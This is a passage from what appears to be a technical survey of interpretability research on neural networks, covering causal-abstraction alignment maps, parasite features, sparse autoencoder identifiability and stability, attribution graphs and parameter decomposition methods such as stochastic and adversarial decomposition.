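| Random weights | Seen in training | Low, roughly in line with the model's accuracy | Near-perfect |
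| Random weights | New | No alignment | No alignment |
| Fully trained | Seen in training | Close to perfect | Near-perfect |
| Fully trained | New | Reasonably high | Perfect |

With new names, the nonlinear map distinguished the trained model from the random one, which it had not done before. It had apparently succeeded on the random model by memorising names. This seems like the strongest reply to the theorem, because it recovers some of the test's value without assuming linearity.

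However, testing generalisation does not solve the problem of choosing between algorithms. The distributive-law experiment used random numbers as inputs, so practically every test input was new, yet both algorithms scored almost perfectly with the nonlinear map. A generalisation test can detect a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned a general rule for producing the rival algorithm's answers.

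### Is linearity a reasonable assumption?

There is some independent reason to expect language models to encode variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. The known counterexamples come from smaller networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, which develop clearly nonlinear "onion" representations. A GPT model trained on the board game Othello also seemed to represent the board nonlinearly, though later work disputes this.

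Whether some other findings are counterexamples depends on how strictly one defines the hypothesis. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. A single direction cannot capture a circle, but a plane can, and DAS can swap a plane as easily as a line if k is set to 2.

The lack of known nonlinear examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most studies of causal abstraction have searched only with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues recognise this circularity. They lean towards linearity because the linear map's IIA followed the language model's learning more closely, but they say they cannot formalise this intuition. Even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that this map may also learn part of the task.

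Another option is to allow flexible maps but report or penalise their complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with *probes*, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A sufficiently powerful probe can learn the variable for itself, so a successful prediction may say little about the network. The proposed remedies included

- measuring how well the same probe can memorise arbitrary labels;
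- plotting accuracy against the probe's complexity;
- measuring how many bits it takes to describe both the probe and its errors.

A plot of this kind would have been useful for the 410-million-parameter model. The full set of maps shows that simpler and simpler ones suffice as training continues, while results from the eight-layer map alone show no effect of training. But researchers still have to decide how to measure complexity and how much of it to accept for a given gain in accuracy. According to Sutter and colleagues, work on probes never settled this question.

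Some later work has kept the restriction to linear maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, for example, uses a linear map and cites the theorem's implication that a match is weaker evidence when the alignment is more flexible.

### Linear maps can also invent a variable

A year after the theorem, several of the same researchers showed that linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm it does not run. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an algorithm that no competent English model should use. It chooses the verb by the subject's gender, so "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

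Suppose a model correctly chooses "is" or "are" using a coordinate n for grammatical number, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are". The model also has a neuron g that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but g has no outgoing connections. A sentence about a man has (g, n) = (−1, −1) and a sentence about a woman has (1, −1), so the model outputs "is" for both.

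Suppose an alignment map uses the coordinates u = g and w = n − 2g. The man's sentence has u = −1 and w = 1. Replacing u with the woman's value, 1, while keeping w at 1 gives g = 1 and n = w + 2g = 3, so the model now outputs "are". The reverse swap gives n = −5, and the model still outputs "is", as the algorithm predicts. On pairs with different genders, the false algorithm passes every time, although gender does not affect the verb in this model.

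The map reads from one direction and writes to another. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever

- one direction cleanly separates the inputs into two groups;
- another direction controls the output;
- the variation within each group is small enough compared with the distance to the point where the output changes.

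The two directions need not have anything to do with each other in the model's normal computation.

Rotations are harder to exploit because they cannot stretch the signal. A rotation with one swapped coordinate can move n by at most half the gap between the two values of g. Here the gap is 2, so n can rise only from −1 to 0, and the model never clearly favours "are". If the values were −3 and 3, a rotation could raise n to 2 and the false algorithm would pass. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

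They then looked for parasite features in real models, using a map only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. The map rotates the whole activation, applies an unrestricted linear map to just two of the new coordinates, and swaps one of them. In Pythia-1B, this made a subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. Rotations alone had some effect but did not consistently produce this control.

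The gender example is harmless because nobody would believe the algorithm, but researchers had taken the other main example seriously. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, although the model gets more than 99% of such sums right. The slightly more flexible map found it, with high accuracy on held-out sums.

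Several results suggest that this carry variable is parasitic rather than genuine. Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the map's two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, but moving along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10. For a genuine variable, whether the subject of an English sentence is singular or plural, the same direction separated the inputs and controlled the output. The map could also make the carry signal change answers by amounts other than 10, which no sensible addition algorithm would do.

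Deleting both dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model's accuracy therefore barely depends on the supposed carry variable, though self-repair could hide some of its importance. The model might still have a real carry variable somewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear form.

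Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathways are a special case of the same problem. But both directions in a parasite feature can be active and useful in ordinary runs, so checking for dormant pathways can miss it. Wu and colleagues' defence of directions with a disconnected part is also weaker when the two directions represent different things, such as gender and number.

Limiting how much a map can stretch activations would exclude some parasites. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* sets such a limit on the linear maps in its definition of a representation. But the rotation example shows that a map can produce a misleading match without stretching activations, and Méloux and colleagues found several perfectly matching algorithms in their XOR networks without training a map. After finding a match, a researcher can test it further by deleting the supposed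 variable, because a network that runs the algorithm should then make the errors the algorithm predicts.

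## Can sparsity alone find the variables a network uses?

Researchers must propose an algorithm before they can run an interchange intervention, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE learns a set of directions from a large sample of a layer's activations, with the constraint that each activation is made up of only a few directions. Researchers hope that these directions are the network's own features.

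### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately from the one they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of coefficients f, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. The nonlinear function σ makes most coefficients zero and the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and its coefficient measures how strongly that direction is present. The columns form a *dictionary*, which is *overcomplete* if it has more directions than the layer has dimensions, as superposition would require. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions on one 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2 Small (*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). The largest used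 about 44 directions at a time.

The loss has two main parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, often the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Researchers usually fix every decoder column at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and stretching the columns. A *TopK* SAE has no penalty and instead keeps only the k largest coefficients.

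Neither term uses the network's later layers or its output, so an ordinary SAE relies on a structural constraint alone. Researchers usually call its directions features, but a feature may not match a variable the network computes.

### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose we know the true dictionary D, and two different codes z and z′, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, produce the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, some set of 2k or fewer columns of D must be linearly dependent. The size of the smallest such set is the *spark* of D, so if spark(D) > 2k, the code is unique. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is intractable in general, so people usually rely on substitute conditions.

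The five features in a plane from the first section have a spark of 3, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The guarantee therefore covers only one active feature at a time, and recovery can fail with two. If we number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon and activate 1 and 3 at strength 1, their sum points exactly along feature 2, with strength about 0.62. A preference for sparsity then selects feature 2, which is inactive, even though the dictionary is perfect.

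An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two SAEs trained on unlimited data would agree on both the dictionary and the codes, apart from order and sign. They give four conditions:

- the reconstruction error is low;
- the data cover the possible activations densely enough;
- features that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions;
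- features occur in varied combinations.

The last condition matters because if two features always appear together in the same proportion, one direction for their sum fits just as well. The third condition has a precise form:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

For small δ, this condition means the directions involved are nearly perpendicular. Classical theory requires it for every sparse combination, which nobody can check in a large dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that come from pairs of codes in the data, and they can measure it on a trained SAE.

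They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different features on some inputs. The usual encoder is also only a matrix followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it may fail to find the best code even when that code is unique. Their modified SAE was more stable and more accurate than a standard TopK SAE.

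Other guarantees relax one condition and tighten another. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require knowing the number of features, but it assumes that they are sparse and have nearly perpendicular directions, and it recovers only the smallest set that explains the data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature, but its conclusions for less sparse features are discouraging.

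### Where language models may fail the conditions

*Enforcing Orderedness* cites a proof that a TopK SAE with zero error and exact sparsity has a unique dictionary, up to order and scale. In practice, though, reconstruction is never perfect. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models left 6% to 17% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part could be noise, but it could also contain features.

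Nobody knows the right dictionary size either, and a larger dictionary can be worse. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six directions can give each colour and shape its own, so a blue square activates two of them. With nine directions, each combination can have its own, and a blue square activates only one. The L1 penalty is also lower in the second case. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2 for using both directions and √2, or about 1.41, for using a single diagonal one. Training for sparsity therefore favours a "blue square" direction even if colour and shape are independent in the data and the network uses them separately.

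They found signs of this in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a first one, to see whether those directions were combinations of simpler ones. A direction for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people and German. This is evidence that many learned features are composites, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it doesn't give a complete list of their parts.

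Features in language are also correlated. Topics affect which words appear, and earlier words affect later ones. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, give conditions for recovering features that influence each other at one token and across tokens, up to order and scale. They assume that

- activations are an invertible linear mixture of the features;
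- the features have a smooth probability density that is positive everywhere;
- the past changes the distribution of the features in enough different ways;
- the network of dependencies is sparse, so that no feature has a neighbour that is also connected to all its other neighbours.

To recover the causal graph among the features, they also assume that directly linked features at the same token do not have identical causes at earlier tokens.

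This result allows correlated features but not superposition, because a mixture of more features than dimensions is not invertible. It also assumes a smooth, positive density, which rules out features that are exactly zero on most inputs. The sparsity is in the connections between features, not in how often they are active. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why an ordinary SAE should work on correlated features in superposition.

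Most of these results assume that activations are linear combinations of features. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) derives this for idealised classifiers. It assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that the correct label probabilities are a linear function of the hidden variables passed through a softmax, which converts scores to probabilities. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the label probabilities depend on, the part of the layer that affects the prediction must be linear in the hidden variables. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear.

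There can still be more hidden variables than dimensions, because the labels may depend on only a few combinations of the variables. If the variables are sparse and those combinations satisfy the spark condition, sparse coding can recover each variable. This gives some theoretical support for the linear assumption, but it is far from a proof that a trained language model meets these conditions.

### Do the same features come back?

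We cannot check recovery directly in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. Instead, we can retrain an SAE with a different random seed and check whether it learns the same features. Researchers often count two features as matching if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Study | Network | Learned features | Average share with a match in another run |
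|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | several sizes | 94% |

The first two rows come from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match, a stricter test than the decoder-only ones in the last two rows. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those of Leask and colleagues, were also more stable than TopK SAEs. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight, and some of these had clear interpretations.

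Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs to compare individual features across runs. Many features returned in almost every run (stable), a smaller group returned in almost none (unstable), and relatively few fell in between. Removing large numbers of unstable features did little damage to reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more. Explanations of unstable features also mentioned word fragments more often (39%, against 11% for stable features).

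The unstable features together occupied a similar subspace in every run, so they were not just noise, but each run divided that subspace into different directions. This resembles the round cloud of two Gaussian features, where the data determine the plane but not its axes. For such features, claims about the subspace may be safer than claims about any one direction.

Another test is to change the dictionary size. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features by *stitching*, which means adding features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. They found that 657 features in the larger dictionary, or 43%, had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that responds to "make sure". An earlier post by Bussmann and Leask gives the share as 35%, and *Position*, the paper on disclosing assumptions, repeats it as about a third. However, the counts in the post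 also come to 43%.

When Bussmann and Leask added the 657 features one at a time, 628 reduced the smaller SAE's error. Most of the other 879 increased the error, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and adding them counted it twice. The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, as they acknowledge. The smaller dictionary also had no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it could be expected to miss some features. But Leask and colleagues found new features at larger sizes too, and conclude that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible features.

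If two runs find different features, at least one of them has not recovered the true features. Finding the same features twice is weaker evidence that they are the true ones, because the sparsity penalty can produce the same wrong feature, such as "blue square", in both runs.

Another response is to look for something that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) attribute the instability to the SAE's loss, which is computed from one layer at a time. They instead use a matrix A to describe how a chosen set of functions of the activations changes from layer to layer. A change of coordinates M turns A into MAM⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Under their assumptions, only the order of the eigenvalues is arbitrary, and the error in estimating them from N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

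But we can't tell from the eigenvalues what the network's variables mean. On the indirect-object task, the directions associated with the eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablations worse than ordinary principal components did. Dhor and Chen conclude that the object they can identify differs from the one people can interpret.

### Interpretable features in random networks

People also judge SAEs by whether their features make sense. In automated interpretability, a language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it. Researchers then test the description with another prompt, for example by asking a model to use it to pick out the texts whose marked words activate the feature.

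Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, SAEs on the random copies scored about as well as SAEs on the trained models. In a control where a word received a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

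One possible explanation is that the text has sparse structure, which even a random network passes on. An SAE could then find a good feature for a particular word even if the network has learned nothing about that word. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found learned variables. Comparing a trained network with a random copy can still reveal differences that the scores don't reflect. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few.

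### Why activity does not predict the effect of an edit

Researchers often choose features by how closely their activity tracks a behaviour, then edit those features to change the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example where this fails. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much.

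The earlier toy networks, where two units always have the same value on ordinary inputs, show why this can happen. If the output copies only the second unit, a regression of the output on the first unit still predicts that raising the first will raise the output, but raising it alone does nothing. Testing on ordinary inputs can't reveal the mistake, because the two units never differ on them.

Guo and colleagues generalise this. Let F(x) be the output for activation x, let x₁ be one observed activation, and let ζ be a direction along which the observed activations never vary. Define

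F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so F and F_ζ produce the same data and the same correlations, regression coefficients and importance scores. But if an edit moves the activation by u on average, its effects under F and F_ζ differ by u·ζ. If any part of u lies outside the observed variation, we can choose ζ to give this difference any value. Scores from natural inputs then don't determine the size or sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about F.

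In their experiments, nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the observed variation. This is partly because they compared at most 11 prompts at a time, which can vary along at most 10 dimensions. More prompts would cover more directions. The result also limits only what researchers can learn from the scores. Researchers have the network, so they can calculate the gradient or run the edit.

Gradients did much better than activity in tests on four models. For features selected by the importance test, the gradient-based effect was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the regression coefficient. When ablating a feature had some effect, the gradient predicted the right direction 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression because it used only activity at the last token, so it often predicted no change, which counted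 as wrong. The gradient's predictions also failed in most cases when Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

One way to get more informative variation is to choose the inputs. The sparse shift autoencoders mentioned earlier, which Joshi and colleagues describe in *Position*, learn from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. If activations are linear combinations of concepts, with x = Dz for one input and x′ = Dz′ for the other, the difference is

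x′ − x = D(z′ − z)

Subtracting one input's representation from the other's cancels everything the two inputs share. For a positive and a negative review of the same film, this leaves mainly the direction for sentiment, even if the reviews contain many other concepts. The sparsity assumption is now that few concepts change within a pair, rather than that few are present in a text. A researcher can choose pairs to make this true.

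The method still cannot separate concepts that always change together. It also does not show whether the network uses the resulting direction to produce its answer, because the comparison changes only the input.

### Feature circuits and attribution graphs

To find out which features the network uses, researchers intervene on them. They write the activation as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + ε

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is the decoder's offset and ε is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. They change one coefficient and leave everything else in place, including ε. Dropping ε would be a second intervention, and its effect could hide that of the first.

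A *sparse feature circuit* is a circuit whose components are SAE features instead of whole attention heads or MLP blocks. Marks and colleagues, who developed the method, estimated each feature's effect with attribution patching, which in this case multiplies the change in the feature's coefficient by the gradient along its direction. Researchers can then check the largest estimates by ablating those features. Leask and colleagues describe an application in which a person removes selected features to make a classifier less biased. If the bias falls, the removed features affect the classifier's decisions, which interpretability scores could not show.

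An *attribution graph* also estimates how features affect one another. In the version Li studies, the link from feature i in one layer to feature j in the next is

W_ji = e_j·J·d_i

where J holds the derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to this layer's, and e_j is the encoder's row for feature j. The graph shows how feature j's score would respond to a small change in feature i. Li then ran the real interventions to see whether the predictions held.

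In TopK SAEs, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases, although the usual graph assumes that the selection stays the same. Suppose an SAE keeps the two features with the highest scores, and the scores are 5, 3 and 2.99. If an intervention raises the third score by 0.02, the third feature's activation jumps from 0 to 3.01 and the second's drops from 3 to 0.

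Li corrected this by predicting every score and then selecting features again. For one pair of Pythia-70M SAEs, the median error in the predicted coefficients fell from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the intervention changed the model's choice of singular or plural verbs. The features that entered or left the selection implied a bigger change in the activation than actually occurred.

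This suggests that some of the apparent effects between features come from the SAE's cutoff and not from the network. In the public TopK SAEs, features entering or leaving the active set accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in coefficients. In an SAE that kept all positive scores, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%, which supports this interpretation. The output comparison covers only one task in a very small model, so a different graph could be better for other tasks or models.

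Overlapping directions cause another problem. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, show, in a simplified linear model, that changing one feature by δ disturbs the readings of all the others by a total squared amount of

δ²·Σ (dᵢ·dₖ)², summed over every other feature k

Even small overlaps can therefore add up when there are many of them. Training an SAE with a penalty on overlap, then fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B around that SAE, reduced the overlap. Replacing the feature for "Mike" with one for "aqua" in a maths problem then made the model call Mike "Aquaman", and it still reached the right answer, 624. This method makes edits cleaner, but it changes the model, so the result does not show that the original model had such separate features.

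A clean effect also doesn't show whether a feature is one variable or several. Ablating a "blue square" feature would change answers about both colour and shape whether the network stores one combined variable or two separate ones. A more informative test would subtract the "red square" direction from the "blue square" direction and add the difference to the activation for a red circle. If colour is a separate variable, the network should now treat the circle as blue.

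## Can constraints on the weights and ablations be combined in one method?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from activations alone, so researchers must intervene afterwards to test whether the network uses them. *Parameter decomposition* includes the interventions in training. It also splits the weights instead of the activations, because the weights define the computation and the activations are only its results. It aims to write the weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which matter on any one input. One group of researchers, first at Apollo Research and later at Goodfire, developed three versions of the method and evaluated each one itself.

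### One matrix, many splits

A weight matrix W maps an incoming activation x to Wx. The simplest kind of matrix has rank one, which means we can write it as uvᵀ for two vectors u and v. It maps x to (v·x)u, so it measures how far x extends along v and outputs that amount along u.

Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, but usually in many ways. Take the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which passes on the values of two neurons unchanged. With a semicolon between rows, three of its splits are

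[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1]
[1 0; 0 1] = ½·[1 1; 1 1] + ½·[1 −1; −1 1]
[1 0; 0 1] = [1 1; 0 0] + [0 −1; 0 1]

The top line handles each neuron separately. The middle line handles their sum and their difference. The bottom line writes the sum of both neurons to neuron 1, then subtracts neuron 2 from it. There are infinitely many other splits, because any invertible matrix M gives one whose pieces are the columns of M, each multiplied by the matching row of M⁻¹. All of these splits produce the same output for every x, so we can't choose between them by requiring the pieces to add up to the original weights.

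The inputs can help us choose between the splits. Suppose only one neuron is active at a time, so that x is (1, 0) or (0, 1). The top split then needs only one piece on each input, because the other piece outputs zero. The middle split needs both pieces on every input, and the bottom split needs both on (0, 1). If we want as few pieces as possible per input, we choose the top split. If the activations were instead along (1, 1) and (1, −1), we would choose the middle one. If both neurons vary freely on every input, all three splits need both pieces, so preferring fewer pieces doesn't help us choose.

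This uses sparsity as an SAE does, except that a piece counts as needed only if removing it changes the network's final output. If the later layers didn't use neuron 2, the piece that writes to neuron 2 in the top split would never be needed, however active that neuron was.

### Choosing parts by attribution

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in January 2025. Each of its parts is a full set of weights for the whole network, so a part can span several layers. On each batch of inputs, the method

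1. uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output;
2. keeps the parts with the largest estimates, up to a fixed number k per input on average, and runs the network on their sum;
3. adjusts the parts to bring this output closer to the original network's.

Two further loss terms make all the parts add up to the original weights and penalise parts of high rank.

The first test was a toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network uses each column of its weight matrix only when the matching feature is present, so the five columns are the natural candidates for its mechanisms. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot recover all five, because they give at most two parts for a matrix of rank two. The learned parts had nearly the same directions as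 the columns (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were only about 89% as long.

A harder test used a network that computed y = x + ReLU(x), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Because there were more functions than neurons, the network spread each function over several neurons. Braun and colleagues found a part for each function, even when they divided the neurons between two layers. However, some parts also computed some of a second function.

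The method was hard to use on larger networks. Every part takes as much memory as the whole network. The results also depended heavily on k, which nobody knows for a real model, and gradient-based estimates of an ablation's effect can be wrong.

### Random ablations

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems in June 2025. They replaced the full-size parts with rank-one pieces that each belong to a single weight matrix. A matrix can have more pieces than its rank, which leaves room for superposition. They also replaced the gradient estimates with a trained predictor, which gives every piece a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each input. The importance limits how much of the piece an ablation may remove:

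m = g + (1 − g)·r

Here m is the fraction of the piece that stays in the network and r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance g = 1 always stays whole, one with g = 0.95 can lose up to 5%, and one with g = 0 can lose any amount. The importances are correct if the output stays about the same for every combination of r values across the pieces.

There are too many choices of r to check them all, so each training step draws the r values at random and penalises any change in the output. With this penalty alone, training could set every importance g to 1, since nothing would then be ablated. A second term therefore penalises the importances by summing |g|^p over all pieces, for some positive power p. A third term trains the pieces to add up to the original weights.

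Allowing ablations in any combination matters because otherwise a decomposition can reduce the number of pieces marked as important by adding pieces that cancel out. The SAE described earlier similarly favors a single "blue square" direction over separate ones for "blue" and "square". Suppose neuron 1 represents "blue", neuron 2 represents "square", and the identity matrix above passes them on. A blue square is then (1, 1), and the top split needs both of its pieces. We can add a third piece for blue squares, ½·[1 1; 1 1], which maps (1, 1) to itself, and a fourth that is its negative, so the total is still the identity. If we mark only the third piece as important on blue squares and remove the other three entirely, the output is exactly right with one piece instead of two.

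But the other three should be removable in any combination. If we remove only the negative piece, the output is (2, 2). If we keep random fractions r₁ and r₂ of the original pieces and r₄ of the negative one, the output is (1 + r₁ − r₄, 1 + r₂ − r₄), which is wrong by varying amounts. Random ablations therefore penalise the special piece, whereas an SAE's sparsity penalty rewards it.

On the toy model of superposition, the stochastic method recovered the columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and less than 1% shrinkage. It also succeeded when Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix in the middle of the network, a case in which the attribution-based method failed. The stochastic method used two of the 20 pieces available for the 2-by-2 identity.

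The two methods gave different results for the output matrix of the 50-neuron network, which carries the neurons' results onwards. The attribution-based method had split the matrix into 100 parts, roughly one per function. The stochastic method found 50 pieces that all matter together, in effect one large part. The researchers had not been sure which answer was right, but they now favour the 50 pieces and attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen k. This seems reasonable, but it makes the "known" mechanisms in this test partly a matter of judgement. In the networks with several layers, the results also depended on the random seed.

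### Ablations that do the most damage

For the blue square, the average squared error under random ablations is 1/3. The worst ablation, which keeps both original pieces and removes the negative one, gives an error of 2. The gap grows with the number of pieces. Suppose 1,000 pieces marked unimportant each shift an output by 0.01, half up and half down, so that they cancel when all are present. Scaling each piece by a random fraction typically moves the output by about 0.09, but removing only the pieces that push down moves it by 5. Random sampling would almost never produce that combination, so a decomposition can pass the random test even if its supposedly irrelevant pieces hold a great deal of computation.

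Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that this happens in practice. When they trained with random ablations alone, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. Their adversarial parameter decomposition therefore trains against such combinations. At each step, gradient ascent adjusts the r values to increase the error, then the method adjusts the pieces and importances to reduce it.

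A fully worst-case test would be too strict, though. In superposition, unused mechanisms still contribute small amounts of interference, which mostly cancel. The arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000 pieces, so an unrestricted search could make a good decomposition fail the test by removing only the interference of one sign. To avoid this, the evaluation has to use the same ablations for a whole batch of text. This exposes faults that recur across many inputs, while interference specific to one input has less effect. During training, the r values carry over from one batch to the next for a similar reason.

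The 2026 version also adds a penalty to encourage simplicity. Two unrelated mechanisms that write in the same direction u can merge into one rank-one piece, because u·v₁ᵀ + u·v₂ᵀ = u·(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. If they never act on the same input, separating them does not lower the importance penalty. The new penalty for a piece that matters n times in a batch is roughly n·log₂(1 + n). A merged piece that matters eight times therefore adds 25.4, whereas two pieces that matter four times each add 18.6 in total.

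The full loss is

L = β₁·(error under worst-case ablations) + β₂·(error under random ablations) + β₃·(importance) + β₄·(frequency of use) + β₅·(leftover weights)

The leftover weights are the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces. The method treats them as one more piece with an importance of zero, so removing them must not change the output either.

| | Attribution-based | Stochastic | Adversarial |
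|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | Full-size sets of weights | Rank-one pieces of one matrix | Rank-one pieces of one matrix |
| Source of importance | Gradients | Trained predictors, one per piece | One trained predictor for all layers |
| Ablations in training | All parts outside the top k | Random | Random and worst-case |
| Simplicity | Penalty on rank | Rank fixed at one | Rank fixed at one, penalty on frequent use |
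| Networks tested | Toy models | Toy models | Language model with 67 million parameters |

### A small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on ordinary text. They split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 of the pieces ended up with more than negligible importance. On average, 205 of them matter at each position in a text.

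To see how much of the model's ability the pieces capture, the researchers measured the loss on new text, where lower is better. They also found the point in training when the original model had the same loss.

| What stays in the network | Loss | Same loss as the original after |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% of training |
| All pieces, without the leftover weights | 2.72 | 82% |
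| Important pieces and random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 pieces therefore give a working language model, but it has lost what the original learned in the last 88% of its training. Late training reduces the loss only slightly, so the shortfall looks larger in the last column than in the middle one. Adding random fractions of the "unimportant" pieces lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so these pieces must still do something useful.

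Worst-case ablations do much more damage. The KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the original, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, 3.8 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly irrelevant pieces are therefore essential to the output. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the decomposition should be more robust, but do not know how robust it needs to be.

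The predictor of importance is also a large network. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. It predicts which pieces matter on an input, but not why they matter.

### Comparison with transcoders

A *transcoder* resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so researchers can use it in place of the block. A per-layer transcoder replaces one block, while features in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP blocks and measured how much the loss increased. With the same number of active parts, the pieces increased the loss less than transcoders with standard training did. This held under three ways of counting parts.

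This comparison favours the pieces, because they are trained to match the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, the best ones raised the loss by 0.18, compared with about 0.42 for the pieces.

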